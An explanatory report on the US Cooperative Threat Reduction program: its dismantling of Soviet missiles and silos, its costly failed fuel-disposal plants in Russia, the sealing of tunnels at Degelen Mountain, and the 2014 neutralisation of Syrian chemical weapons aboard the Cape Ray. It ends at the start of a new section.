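An SS-18 is a liquid-fuelled Soviet intercontinental missile that sits in an underground silo and can carry ten nuclear warheads. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2002 Amended Budget Submission* sets out a plan for CTR to help Russia eliminate 90 SS-18 silos and 366 missiles of this and two other types. Russia had consented to the work, but destroying a silo still required several organisations on each side, and most of them could stop it.

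### From a request to a wrecked silo

A dismantlement project starts with a request from the country that owns the missiles. Russia had to scrap missiles to stay within its treaty limits, but disposing of their fuel was an obstacle. The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Cooperative Threat Reduction Program Liquid Propellant Disposition Project* (2002) puts the amount at 30,000 metric tons of a fuel called heptyl and 123,000 tons of oxidiser, the chemical that lets fuel burn without air. By the mid-1990s the heptyl depots were full, which left nowhere to put the fuel drained from more missiles.

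If the Pentagon takes the job, its policy office negotiates an implementing agreement, and DTRA's CTR directorate manages the project day to day. An August 1993 agreement covered Russia's long-range weapons. The two sides usually amended it once a year to add money, so either could hold up new work by not signing. The Russian partner was first a committee for the defence industries and then, from 2000, the Russian Aviation and Space Agency. The space agency could sign for the government, but the fuel belonged to the Ministry of Defence.

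DTRA also needs a contractor. In August 2000 it hired Kellogg, Brown and Root, an American engineering company, to dismantle missiles and their launchers, move the fuel and run the plants that would dispose of it. DTRA calls firms in this role integrating contractors because they manage the whole job and supply equipment, training and transport.

At the missile base, Russian troops remove the warheads, which Russia keeps. Crews pump the fuel and the oxidiser into tank containers and send them by rail to a depot. The United States supplied 670 of these containers, 125 flatbed railcars and seven cranes. Once the missile is empty, workers can cut it up and demolish the silo.

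The START treaty set rules for what counted as destruction. Crews had to dig out a silo or blow it up, and leave the hole open long enough for satellites to photograph it. The Department of Defense Office of the Inspector General's *Solid Rocket Motor Disposition Facility Project* (2003) gives the rules for solid-fuel missiles, which the program also handled. If a rocket stage still had its fuel inside, crews had to burn it or blow it up. They also had to crush the motor casing, flatten it, blow it up or cut it in two.

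Treaty inspections and satellite images then confirm that the missile and silo are gone, and CTR auditors separately verify that Russia has used the American equipment as agreed. Neither check covered the fuel in the depots, so inspectors could confirm that an SS-18 had been destroyed without anyone in Washington knowing where its fuel had gone.

The work can stop because Congress doesn't fund it, the Russian agency won't sign, or the American on-site manager suspends it. It can also stop because somebody outside the agreement doesn't cooperate, such as the ministry that owns the fuel or a regional government that controls the land. When nobody blocked the work, it moved at a respectable pace. A press release from Lugar (2005) reports that the program destroyed 41 SS-18 missiles and 22 of their silos in 2004.

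### What the scorecard counts

DTRA kept a running count of what the program had helped to remove. Its *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) gives the count as of 31 May 2013, about two weeks before the umbrella agreement with Russia expired. The first column of figures covers the former Soviet Union and Albania.

| | Stock around 1994 | Removed by 31 May 2013 | Target for 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads deactivated | 13,300 | 7,616 | 9,265 |
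| Intercontinental missiles | 1,473 | 926 | 1,288 |
| Missile silos | 831 | 498 | 652 |
| Mobile missile launchers | 442 | 197 | 359 |
| Bombers | 233 | 155 | 155 |
| Nuclear missiles carried by aircraft | 906 | 906 | 906 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 728 | 492 | 612 |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 936 | 695 | 748 |
| Missile submarines | 48 | 33 | 40 |
| Nuclear test tunnels and holes sealed | 194 | 194 | 194 |
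| Chemical agent (metric tons) | 39,986 | 4,127.8 | 5,476.6 |

The nuclear totals barely changed after May 2013. *The impact of CTR programs on reducing the threat from nuclear weapons* (Moon, 2017), a set of slides for a National Academy of Sciences symposium, gives totals from about 2015. The figures for warheads, launchers, bombers and submarines are the same, and only four more missiles had been eliminated. The chemical total had grown by 605.7 tons. According to the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Celebrating the 25th Anniversary of the Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2016), the program had destroyed more than 1.6 million chemical munitions.

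The cost of all this is harder to estimate. Congress had appropriated $5.1 billion for CTR by the end of the 2003 budget year, an average of $425 million a year. At that rate the total would have passed $9 billion by 2013, but this extrapolation could be off by a lot. Dividing the total by the number of missiles wouldn't give the cost per missile, because the program also paid for other work, such as disease laboratories and better security at 24 warhead storage sites.

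A "deactivated" warhead has not necessarily been dismantled. Lugar's release describes the 312 warheads that the program deactivated in 2004 as removed from Russian missile systems. A removed warhead may go to a factory where workers take it apart or to a depot, and a government could in principle mount a stored warhead on something else. The scorecard has lines for storage sites and for trains that carried nuclear weapons (616 shipments by May 2013), but none for dismantled warheads. The 13,300 in the first column is also only about half of the 27,000 weapons that the Soviet Union left behind, presumably because it excludes the shorter-range ones.

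DTRA printed a "percent achieved" beside each line of its scorecards, but these percentages are best ignored. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) for January lists 910 intercontinental missiles destroyed, or 87.4 percent of the target. By May the program had destroyed 926, but the percentage had fallen to 71.9 because the target had risen from 1,041 to 1,288. Bombers are listed at 100 percent, although 78 of the 233 were never part of the target. Even the running total of deactivated warheads fell, from 7,619 in the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2012) for June to 7,610 in that November's scorecard.

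The table is a good record of what CTR helped to destroy, but it doesn't reliably show how much would still exist without the program. START already obliged Russia to cut its long-range forces, and treaty dates drove much of the program's workload. For example, the Pentagon planned three units for processing missile fuel, but dropped one when the deadline under a second treaty, START II, moved from 2003 to 2007. However, Russia was short of money in the 1990s, and without the program it might well have missed its deadlines or left fuelled missiles in their silos for years.

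The table doesn't include the benefit Nunn and Lugar cared about most, which was fewer chances for theft. Moon asks what would have happened without the program's nuclear security work, and counting missiles can't answer that question.

### The Pentagon's own doubts about its numbers

Congress noticed the problem and, in the defence act for 2010, told the Pentagon to develop better measures of the program's effect. The Pentagon reported back in September 2010. *Improving Metrics for the Department of Defense Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (2012), a National Academy of Sciences review that Congress mandated, reprints the report, which is franker than one might expect.

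The Pentagon kept the old counts for weapons destruction, which an earlier Academy study had endorsed in 2009 because cutting up a launcher is a distinct event with a clear end. But the Pentagon conceded that counting works badly for prevention. Measuring the biological program by the number of laboratories built, for instance, might give managers a reason to build unneeded laboratories when the existing staff needed training. Counting radars and patrol boats has the same problem, since a border force with plenty of both may still fail to share what it sees.

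The chemical figures have a different weakness. They credit CTR with the whole output of Shchuch'ye, a Russian plant that CTR helped to build, although Russians ran it and other countries had helped to complete it. An automated system there weighed the nerve agent that came out of each munition. Russian staff compiled the totals, and American staff at the plant collected them every week. By 3 August 2010 the plant had processed 532,806 munitions and 1,461.8 tons of agent. By then the American contribution was mostly technical advice and help with repairs. The Pentagon's reason for using the tonnage seems fair up to a point. It considered the tonnage the best available sign that its advice worked, because the amount it spent on advice could not show whether the advice was working.

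The Pentagon itself pointed out the largest gap in its measures, which is that they don't "attempt to determine whether the activities of the CTR program are the 'right' activities". They can show that a project destroyed 20 silos, but not whether the same money would have done more good if spent on fences around a warhead depot. The second question is more important for anyone who wants to use CTR as a model.

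### Degelen Mountain

Closing the old tunnels at Degelen Mountain was among the program's most demanding jobs. The mountain is part of the Semipalatinsk test site in Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union set off nuclear devices underground. Some of the experiments left plutonium in the tunnels, and after the Soviet collapse, people broke in to strip out metal for scrap.

A mining crew can close a tunnel with rock and concrete, but it can't tell from the entrance which tunnels contain plutonium, how much there is or what form it is in. These facts determine whether a plug at the entrance is enough. The people most likely to know them were the scientists who had worked on the tests, many of whom were Russian. The mountain was in Kazakhstan, and much of the money was American. Scientists from all three countries had to share information about old secret experiments before the crews could seal the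 right places in the right way.

One can call the result a success in the sense that the plutonium is now much harder to reach, though most of it is still inside the mountain. The scorecard does not show the difficult part. The February 2010 edition, which Moon reproduces, already lists all 194 test tunnels and holes as sealed, but work on the plutonium at Degelen went on until 2012. The project needed scientists mainly for what they already knew, and much less for new discoveries.

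### The rocket fuel that wasn't there

The heptyl from Russia's missiles was to go to Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. In the original agreement, the Pentagon offered Russia eight mobile incinerators to burn it. In 1994 the two sides settled on the more ambitious option of a plant that would turn the fuel into commercial products, and the following year the Pentagon hired the Thiokol Corporation to build it. DTRA hired Bechtel in 1999 to design a similar system for the oxidiser.

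By April 2002 the heptyl plant was virtually complete, and the contractor expected to start it up in July. But in January, Russian space officials had hinted in conversation that there might be no heptyl to process. When the head of DTRA's CTR directorate telephoned Moscow on 13 February, his Russian counterpart confirmed that the fuel had gone to the commercial Proton rocket, which launches satellites, and to missile tests, leaving the storage tanks almost empty.

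The United States had spent $95.5 million on the two plants and at least $41.7 million on moving and storing the fuel and oxidiser. Russia's defence ministry then sold some of this propellant to a rocket manufacturer. While DTRA decided what to do with the heptyl plant, guarding and maintaining it cost more than $197,000 a month. The options included mothballing it for $600,000 or selling the valuable parts for about $3 million.

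When the two governments first discussed the fuel, Russia's space program was shrinking, from 34 launches of heptyl-fuelled rockets in 1990 to 20 in 1992. In September 1993 the United States signed a separate agreement that let Russia sell satellite launches to foreign customers. This created a market for the fuel while another part of the American government was planning to get rid of it. From 1995 to mid-2002 Russia launched 102 heptyl-fuelled rockets, which used 12,500 tons. Engine tests may have used a lot more.

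The Pentagon had some warning. Russian officials said as early as December 1992 that they would use part of the missile fuel for launches, although they put the amount at only 3,000 tons. DTRA started listing risks in its project plans in 2000 but never included the risk that Russia would use the fuel.

Russia doesn't seem to have broken any promise, because the agreement didn't require it to hand over the fuel. The agreement also didn't let Americans measure what was in the tanks, and Pentagon policy officials told the inspector general that they had never asked for that right. Russia said that plans kept changing, and that it couldn't inform the Americans properly without harming its own plans for eliminating missiles. The project manager at the Russian space agency assigned 75 percent of the blame for not telling DTRA to the defence ministry and 25 percent to his own agency. He said that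 he had found out himself only in December 2001, and that ministry officials had kept asking him when the plant would be ready. The auditors didn't contact the ministry to get its account.

The audits were the closest thing to a safeguard. American teams visited three times between 1996 and 1999 to check the tank containers. On the last two visits they compared serial numbers with a list and noted each container's condition, but they relied on their Russian escorts to tell them what was inside. They had neither the equipment nor the training to open the tanks safely. The visits stopped after June 1999 because the two sides hadn't agreed on new procedures.

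By then the auditors belonged to an agency that employed many weapons scientists, yet the team that had to find out what was in a tank still lacked the technical skills it needed. This suggests that putting research and fieldwork under one director does not automatically give field teams those skills. Better training would have been of limited help, because the team still had no right to enter the depots or look at the railway records, which would have shown where the fuel was going.

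The failure cost a lot of money but did little damage to disarmament. Crews had emptied the missiles, and most of the fuel was gone because Russia had found a cheaper way to use it up than the one America was building.

### The plant without any land

Solid-fuel missiles are harder to dismantle because crews can't pump out the propellant. In April 1997 the Pentagon signed a $52.4 million contract with Lockheed Martin for a plant in the Russian city of Perm. The plant would burn 17,494 tons of solid propellant in a closed system that captured the fumes, and dispose of 916 motor casings. The work was due to finish by 2002.

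A panel of technical evaluators had rated most of the proposal as high risk that January, because nobody had used the closed burning process at production speed or tested it on a motor of this size. They lowered the rating to moderate after Lockheed Martin's final offer, but they remained worried about environmental permits, which they called "a political rather than a technical issue" and said might be extremely difficult to get. On 14 April a senior official at the Russian defence ministry also warned in writing that people in Perm would block the plant and that Moscow probably couldn't overrule them, but the Pentagon still awarded the contract.

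Perm rejected the plant in December 1997. Russia's prime minister moved it to Votkinsk, in the Udmurt Republic, and the process started again. Residents protested there too, and the regional government postponed its decision on the land until after local elections in April 2002. At a meeting that July, the Russian space agency said the land would be available by the end of September. In January 2003, the agency told the Pentagon to give up.

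By April 2003 the project had cost $99.7 million, most of it spent while the site was in doubt. DTRA and its predecessor had paid the main contractor $17.5 million by the time it completed a feasibility study in May 1999. Russian officials then reviewed the study for two years, while design and site preparation continued at a cost of $55 million. After they approved it, the project cost another $27.2 million, although DTRA still had no land to build on.

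The inspector general found that the agreement with Russia didn't mention this plant or make anyone responsible for getting the land. The original contract covered the whole job, from design to construction, and at no point required DTRA to decide whether to continue. DTRA's project plans first listed the land as a risk in April 2002. DTRA couldn't produce evidence that it had ever asked Russia for land, or find the original plan for the purchase. A former project manager had kept his files on a laptop, and someone had since erased them.

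I suspect that most large organisations have a laptop like this somewhere, and better filing wouldn't have changed the outcome in Votkinsk.

Under Russian rules, the federal government couldn't allocate the land without the local government's agreement. The town could therefore refuse the project even after much negotiation had secured Moscow's consent.

### What DTRA changed afterwards

*Cooperative Threat Reduction* (2005), a report by GAO, which audits federal programs for Congress, puts the combined loss from the two projects at almost $200 million. GAO found that the Pentagon had managed the program better since 2003, though some problems remained.

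Most of the new controls dealt with Russia's promises. From July 2002, American and Russian officials met twice a year to review every project that depended on an unwritten Russian commitment. DTRA and the Pentagon's policy office also began writing plans with their Russian partners that set out each project's assumptions, milestones and risks, and who was responsible for what. An amendment of August 2002 let the Pentagon audit any money that Russia made from American assistance.

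DTRA also changed how it contracted for work. It gave standing contracts to five large companies and started ordering work from them in phases, so that it could stop between phases and lose much less money if a town refused a plant. Votkinsk was an early test. In August 2002 DTRA hired Bechtel to build the plant there, but it ordered only the planning and held back construction until Russia provided the land. Russia never did, and DTRA had spent just $1.1 million on that contract.

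DTRA proposed to pay Russia a fixed fee for each rocket motor after Russia had burned it, so Russia would bear the risk of failure. The United States expected to spend up to $44.9 million on temporary missile storage and on improving Russia's existing burning facilities, less than half of what it had lost at Votkinsk.

The inspector general also wanted future agreements to state what would happen if Russia failed to deliver. The Pentagon's policy chief agreed to consider this but doubted it would be good policy. His caution is understandable, because a program that works by invitation can impose few penalties other than stopping its help.

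### How much of this was research?

Nine of the eleven rows in the scorecard table describe work that engineers already broadly knew how to do, such as cutting up bombers and demolishing silos. The work was dangerous and needed skilled people, but it didn't depend on new science. The exceptions mostly involved what the weapons contained.

The best example of this development work is the process for destroying nerve agent at Shchuch'ye. Russian scientists had developed it, and the American side evaluated it, improved it and scaled it up to work in a factory. The American side also designed and tested the machinery for handling the munitions. Ukraine's solid-fuel SS-24 missiles required some development too. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency supported a plant in Ukraine that would wash the propellant out of the motors with water and then burn the empty casings.

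The Krasnoyarsk and Votkinsk projects were also among the more inventive. A Russian official described the heptyl plant at Krasnoyarsk as new technology that neither side had fully understood at the start, and the closed burning process for solid motors at Votkinsk was unproven. Russia had cruder alternatives to both. It could use the heptyl in its own rockets and burn the motors on open stands, though open burning would cause some air pollution nearby.

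Neither plant ever operated, so nobody found out whether the technology worked, and there is too little evidence to conclude that the research caused the failures. But new technology takes time, and circumstances could change in the meantime. The heptyl units were due to start work by the end of 1997, and Russia had begun recycling the fuel for commercial launches the year before. Russian officials gave mixed accounts of how much the delay mattered. The official response in May 2002 opened with the delay, but the same director told auditors in June that it had made little difference.

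On this evidence, the program needed scientific judgement more often than new research. The evaluators supplied that judgement in 1997 and were right about the permits. The people running the project received their warning but went ahead without a plan for dealing with it.

### What the program did in 2025

By 2025 hardly any of the work resembled the removal of an SS-18, and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency lists no silos, submarines or warheads among its examples for the year. The program finished renovating a high-security laboratory for animal diseases in Thailand and delivered detection equipment to the border police in Romania. It trained 20 people from a Moroccan police forensic institute to identify toxins, and ran an exercise with South Korean teams whose wartime job is to examine nuclear sites. At Semipalatinsk, the test site that includes Degelen, it completed a garage for the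 vehicles of Kazakhstan's nuclear emergency centre.

The disposal of the million pounds of seized sodium perchlorate was the closest thing to the old work. Manufacturers can convert sodium perchlorate into ammonium perchlorate, the oxidiser in many solid rocket motors. DTRA claims that the disposal prevented an adversary from building and using "several" ballistic missiles.

The quantity makes this plausible. A million pounds is about 450 metric tons, roughly the weight of the propellant in 24 of the motors the Votkinsk plant would have burned. But the claim is true only if the buyer couldn't replace the shipment, and DTRA doesn't name the buyer or the country that made the seizure.

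## How a laboratory design came to destroy Syria's chemical weapons at sea

In the summer of 2014, American chemists on a cargo ship in the Mediterranean destroyed 600 metric tons of Syria's most dangerous chemicals, using a machine that had not existed eighteen months earlier. DTRA paid for the first model with research money and for the voyage with CTR money, so this is probably the best single test of whether joining research with fieldwork achieves anything.

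### A request eight months before the attack

In 2011, the year Syria's civil war started, DTRA began looking for ways to deal with the country's chemical weapons. Its planners worked through the options with US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. They shared the analysis with DTRA's research directorate, which began comparing technologies. Kenneth Myers, DTRA's director at the time, later told a Senate subcommittee that the work showed the United States had no good way to get rid of bulk chemical agent in a foreign country, particularly a hostile one (*Proliferation Prevention Programs*, 2014). The Army knew how to break these chemicals down with water, a process called hydrolysis, but it had only done so in large fixed plants, according to Physics Today's *Portable lab can eliminate stockpiles of chemical weapons* (2013).

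On 27 December 2012 the Threat Reduction Advisory Committee, a panel that advises the Pentagon, sent a formal request to the Army's Edgewood Chemical Biological Center in Maryland and to the Army organisation that ran the disposal plants. Tim Blades, who led Edgewood's field team, lists the committee's conditions in his slides (Blades, *Field Deployable Hydrolysis System Design and Deployment*). The technology had to exist already or be ready within six to twelve months, and it had to destroy liquid agent in bulk at a remote and possibly unsafe site.

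That same month DTRA's deputy director, Major General Jay Santee, visited Edgewood and presented the problem as a hypothetical. Feeney (2024) describes the meeting in *Army Marks 10-Year Anniversary of Syrian Chemical Agent Destruction*. The visitors suggested incineration. Blades rejected it because an incinerator would take too long to build and need too many people and supplies, and he proposed hydrolysis instead. Feeney also writes that Syria had already agreed to hand over its stockpile by then, but Syria agreed about nine months later. The error makes the project look like a response to the deal, when it was started in case somebody might one day need the machine.

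On 28 January 2013 the Pentagon told Edgewood to demonstrate a system by the end of July. The first $1.6 million from DTRA arrived on 4 February, 39 days after the committee's request, and the rest followed in March. By then the Pentagon had asked for a complete system that was ready to deploy and had moved the deadline up to 1 July.

Blades's slides identify DTRA as the funder of research and technology for the Chemical and Biological Defense Program, so the money almost certainly came from the science budget that DTRA manages for that program rather than from DTRA's own research lines or CTR. It covered only the first prototype. The Joint Program Executive Office for Chemical and Biological Defense, which develops and buys equipment for the armed services, paid for the second and third. Feeney says Blades requested $3 million for all three.

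More than 50 Edgewood employees spent 13,000 hours on the design and construction, according to the Edgewood Chemical Biological Center (2013). Chemists tested reagents at different strengths, engineers modelled how the equipment would shake in transport, and the field team assembled it. The team borrowed heavily from earlier Army work. The process came from an Army plant at Aberdeen, Maryland, that had destroyed 1,621 tons of mustard agent between 2003 and 2005, and the team reused two of its surplus reactor vessels. Another Army plant had destroyed 127 tons of DF, the sarin ingredient that later made up most of the ship's cargo.

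The team demonstrated the Field Deployable Hydrolysis System on 27 June 2013, six months to the day after the committee's request. DTRA and Edgewood transferred the technology to the Joint Program Executive Office the same day. A second trial ran from 16 to 22 September, and by May 2014 the Pentagon had seven systems. Under the early plans, six of them would have operated at two or three sites on land.

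### Turning a weapon into waste

DF, or methylphosphonic difluoride, is one of the two ingredients of a binary sarin weapon, in which the nerve agent forms only when they mix. Each DF molecule has two fluorine atoms attached to a phosphorus atom. Water removes them one at a time:

CH₃POF₂ + H₂O → CH₃PO(OH)F + HF (very fast)

CH₃PO(OH)F + H₂O → CH₃PO(OH)₂ + HF (fast)

This leaves methylphosphonic acid, which contains no fluorine, and hydrogen fluoride, which forms a dangerously corrosive acid in water. Based on molecular weights, pure DF yields about 40 percent of its weight in hydrogen fluoride, so Syria's 581 tons would have produced roughly 230 tons. The operators therefore add sodium hydroxide, a strong alkali, which neutralises the acid and produces salts.

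Water can react with sulfur mustard at its two chlorine atoms. Mustard dissolves poorly, so the operators stir it into water heated to as much as 90°C. The chlorine comes off as hydrochloric acid, leaving thiodiglycol, an oily liquid far less poisonous than mustard.

Both reactions take place in a titanium tank that holds 2,200 gallons, or about 8,300 litres. A treatment cycle lasts three hours, and one system can process five to 25 tons a day, depending on the chemical. It needs a crew of 15 per shift. The parts fit into 20-foot shipping containers along with generators, water heaters and a small laboratory, and a team can have it all running within ten days of arrival.

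The main drawback is the waste, which takes up five to 14 times the volume of the original chemical and which someone still has to accept and treat.

Technicians in the laboratory identify the chemical before treatment, then check whether the reaction is complete by testing samples of the waste with instruments that separate its ingredients and identify each one by its mass. The design target was 99.9 percent destruction, which for 600 tons would still leave up to 600 kilograms, diluted in a huge amount of liquid. After the mission, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) put the reduction in toxicity at 99.9 percent or better, as TASS reported in August 2014.

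### No country would take the chemicals

On 21 August 2013, sarin killed people in Ghouta, on the edge of Damascus. Estimates of the death toll range from a few hundred to more than 1,400. The United States threatened air strikes against the Syrian government, and on 14 September Syria agreed to give up its chemical weapons.

American and Russian negotiators had worked out the terms over three days in Geneva. In Feeney's account, the Russians dismissed portable hydrolysis as "totally impossible" until Jeff Harris, an engineer from the Joint Program Executive Office, took them through a diagram of the system. A Russian chemical weapons expert then said it would work. On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council adopted a destruction plan, and the UN Security Council backed it the same day in resolution 2118. The OPCW council added detailed requirements on 15 November. Everything was to be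 eliminated by 30 June 2014.

No government volunteered to have the worst of the chemicals destroyed on its soil. DTRA, Edgewood and the Joint Program Executive Office had already suggested using a ship, which would have plenty of water and be easier to guard. In November the Pentagon chose the Cape Ray, a 647-foot government cargo ship with an unusually roomy trailer deck. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the United States had never neutralised chemical weapons at sea.

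CTR now took over the cost of converting and running the ship, and it supplied most of the equipment for packing the chemicals and moving them out of Syria. A determination from October 2012 already allowed CTR to work in the Middle East, and the joint OPCW and UN mission had asked for help.

The conversion began on 2 December, and the ship left for the Mediterranean on 27 January 2014. Workers put two hydrolysis systems and all the storage for Syrian chemicals on one deck. They sealed the deck, kept its air pressure low so that any leak would draw air inward, and fitted carbon filters to the ventilation. Only reagents and treated waste would move between decks. The team replaced rigid pipes with flexible ones and set limits on how far the ship could roll before work had to stop. During a three-day trial in an Atlantic gale, they learned what else needed bolting down.

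Then they waited for months in Rota, Spain. Syria was handing over its stockpile slowly and blamed the war, according to ABC News' *U.S. Ship Completes Destruction of Syria's Most Dangerous Chemicals* (2014). Danish and Norwegian ships led the collection, with support from Britain, Finland, Russia and China. Hersman (2014), a Pentagon policy official, told the Senate that by April the ships had removed almost half of the chemicals. The Cape Ray took on its cargo in the Italian port of Gioia Tauro on 2 July, two days after the deadline for destroying the whole stockpile.

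### Forty-two days at sea

Work began on 7 July 2014. The crew had destroyed all 581 tons of DF by 13 August and finished the 19.8 tons of mustard on 17 August. The two systems together averaged about 14 tons a day, more than twice the minimum in the design. OPCW's *U.S. Completes Destruction of Sarin Precursors from Syria on the Cape Ray* (2014) records that OPCW inspectors on board monitored the work continuously. The ship treated less than half of Syria's 1,300-ton stockpile, although Feeney credits it with all of it. Other countries took the rest, which was less dangerous.

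The chemistry worked, but when the crew neutralised the acid, salts settled in the mixing tanks as a clay-like sludge that they could neither flush nor scoop out. So they bypassed the tanks, piped alkali through hoses directly to the waste containers on the upper deck, and stirred the mixture there with compressed air.

This added to a worse problem, which was that the ship was becoming top-heavy. It was burning the fuel stored at the bottom, while liquid from the hold was ending up on the upper deck as waste. Blades and the ship's engineer noticed that the Cape Ray was taking too long to right itself after each wave. They calculated that it could operate for 39 days, plus a few to reach port, before it was in real danger of capsizing. After the voyage, members of the team redid the calculations and found that the ship had been in the danger zone for a week before the mission ended. The living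 quarters on deck had been heavier than they thought, and the gauges had undercounted the liquid in the tanks.

People on Crete had worried about an accident and its effect on tourism. The Pentagon never published the ship's position, but Greek press reports put it west of the island. The Greek and Italian branches of Greenpeace took up the cause and assembled a flotilla of fishing boats and yachts, but bad weather kept it away.

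Officials answered the critics by pointing to the layers of containment on board and the presence of international inspectors. The OPCW afterwards called the destruction of the DF safe and environmentally sound, and the Pentagon claimed, according to DoD News, that the mission had "no impact to the surrounding environment". There is no evidence of a spill, but a good outcome is weak evidence that the plan was safe. The stability error shows that the critics had more reason to worry than anyone on board realised. If the ship entered the danger zone a week before the last batch, most or all of the mustard was still on board, because the crew left it until last. The strongest defence of the operation is that the alternative was to leave the chemicals in a country at war.

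The waste went to Finland and Germany for treatment as industrial waste, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Ship Neutralizes Syrian Chemical Arms* (2014), and the last of it was ashore by 5 September.

DTRA's budget documents don't list a separate cost for the voyage. CTR's $63 million for chemical weapons in 2014 also covered work in Libya and Russia, so less than $63 million of that year's money went to the ship. That figure presumably excludes the naval escort and the Danish and Norwegian ships, and the machine that made the mission possible was probably one of its cheapest parts.

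### What Syria kept back

The Cape Ray could destroy only what Syria declared and delivered. All the declared chemicals that left the country in 2014 have been destroyed, and the OPCW has verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities on Syria's original list. But the list was incomplete. Syrian forces used sarin against civilians in Khan Shaykhun in 2017, as Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* (2026) reports. In 2021 the OPCW's member states suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation.

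Inspectors made little headway until rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024 and the new government let them in. Syria had declared 26 locations, but the OPCW now has information about more than 100 others that may have been involved in the weapons programme. In May 2026 its inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, along with chemicals and equipment, at several of them. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) also describes buried, rotting barrels. Samples from them contained two chemical warfare agents. At a site near Aleppo, 75 undeclared cylinders disappeared after Syria reported them, and the Syrian army opened an investigation.

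Syria's ambassador to the OPCW reported more than 70 rockets and bombs, plus raw ingredients for sarin, according to The National (2026). The American representative told the Security Council in September that the munitions resembled the types used at Ghouta and Khan Shaykhun (United Nations, *The situation in the Middle East*, 2026).

The new government corrected the declaration in June, adding a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents. The OPCW restored Syria's rights in July. In August its inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction in Syria since 2014. The bombs were empty, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*, so the job was much smaller than the Cape Ray's, and Syria could do it on its own territory.

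The search for Syria's chemical weapons continues. By September 2026, the OPCW had resolved only seven of the 26 problems it had raised since 2014 about Syria's original declaration, and the other 19 may involve large amounts of agent. Syria has handed over more than 100,000 documents, but landmines, damaged sites and missing records still slow the work, according to Arab News' *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog*. In early November, inspectors identified what they believe is more equipment for making or using chemical weapons, as Ibrahim (2026) reports in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*.

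The 2014 mission was still worthwhile, since leaving 600 tons of sarin ingredient and mustard in Syria would have been terrible. But the 99.9 percent figure, based on tests in the ship's laboratory, covers only how much of each batch was destroyed. Nobody on board could tell how much Syria had kept.

### How much of this needed one agency?

Myers told the senators that the Syrian work was "truly a Team effort" while presenting a budget request of $1.27 billion. The dates support part of his claim. DTRA's planners had studied the problem for more than a year before the committee's request, and its research staff knew what the planners had found. This may be why the money arrived in 39 days. When the ship needed funding, the same agency had a program with the authority, contractors and money.

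Other parts of the story fit less well. The Joint Program Executive Office was willing to pay for two of the three prototypes, so DTRA wasn't the only possible backer. The office also took over the technology after the first demonstration, and its engineer explained the system in Geneva. CTR would have needed to hire a ship and bring in Edgewood's specialists whether or not it shared a director with the people who had funded the prototype.

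The early start looks more important than the organisation chart, perhaps mainly because of its effect on the negotiations. Suppose Edgewood had started from nothing on 14 September 2013 and again taken six months. It would have had a prototype in mid-March, and after two months of fitting out, the ship would have been ready in mid-May. That is too late to finish by the June deadline but well before the chemicals arrived, so Syria's delays would have made up for the late start. In September, however, nobody could count on those delays, and the negotiators needed a method that both sides believed in. If Feeney's story about Geneva is right, the prototype had already been useful before it treated any Syrian chemicals, but the other errors in the article are a reason to treat the story with some caution.

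Edgewood could build the system so quickly because the chemistry was old. Unlike the burning process planned for Votkinsk, it had already worked at full scale. Edgewood's new work was to make the equipment small, portable and later seaworthy. This was mostly engineering, though a research budget helped pay for it.

The operation depended on Syria's agreement to give up the chemicals. Before September 2013, the Americans had a working machine but no legal way to use it on Syrian agent. The Pentagon credited "diplomacy backed by a willingness to use military force" in a statement on the day it announced that the work was complete.

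Edgewood, an Army laboratory outside DTRA, combined research and fieldwork most closely. Its chemists worked out the recipes, its field team assembled the machine, and 64 of its specialists were due to sail with it. When the tanks filled with sludge in the middle of the Mediterranean, some of the system's designers were among those who had to find another way to run it.

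## What is gained and lost by keeping research and fieldwork in one agency

The argument for a joint agency is that scientists and field teams who share an employer will help each other more often, as they did on the Cape Ray. People in the field can tell researchers which problems still need solving. Researchers who deal with real sites learn things they would miss in a laboratory. An agency that expects to do a job itself has a reason to build the tools before anyone asks for them. A team that meets something it doesn't understand can ask specialists at home, a service the Pentagon calls technical reachback.

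Each part of this argument is plausible, and DTRA has examples for each. But an example supports the argument only if the same work would have been harder for two separate agencies, and that is doubtful for most of DTRA's examples.

### Questions from the field

Suppose soldiers find a leaking tank at an abandoned chemical works. They can read the label, estimate the tank's size and measure the wind, but they can't work out how far the vapour will travel. They send these details to specialists in the United States, who run a computer model of the leak and send back a map of the area to clear. If the wind changes, the soldiers ask for a new map.

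Reachback needs research because its answers depend on how accurate the models are. DTRA says one of its applied research projects develops models and computing for the reachback teams. In 2025 its researchers also finished two of three planned tests of what happens when a weapon hits a store of chemical or biological agent, and began comparing the results with the models' predictions. The models have to estimate how much agent the strike destroys and how much it releases into the surrounding area.

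In theory, a specialist in a joint agency who keeps getting a question that the model handles badly can take it to the colleague who wrote the model. DTRA names reachback among its core functions, but the accomplishments it lists for 2025 include no question from the field and no model that changed because of one. Such cases may well exist but be secret.

Reachback is also weaker evidence for a joint agency than it appears. The tools behind it serve the combatant commands, other American agencies and foreign partners, all outside DTRA. If the service works for them, it would presumably also work for a separate agency's inspectors, provided they had a secure line and someone assigned to answer it.

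Field problems reach DTRA's researchers in much the same way. On 24 March 2026 the agency's acting director, Major General Lyle Drew, took technical advisers to Fort Huachuca in Arizona to discuss finding tunnels under the southern border. The military's media service, DVIDS (2026), reported that other DTRA advisers had surveyed the area on the ground the day before and that the visitors flew over it by helicopter. The researchers could see the terrain their sensors would have to work in. But a military task force outside DTRA was responsible for the problem, and the visit had so far led only to plans for more visits.

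### A bomb for buried targets

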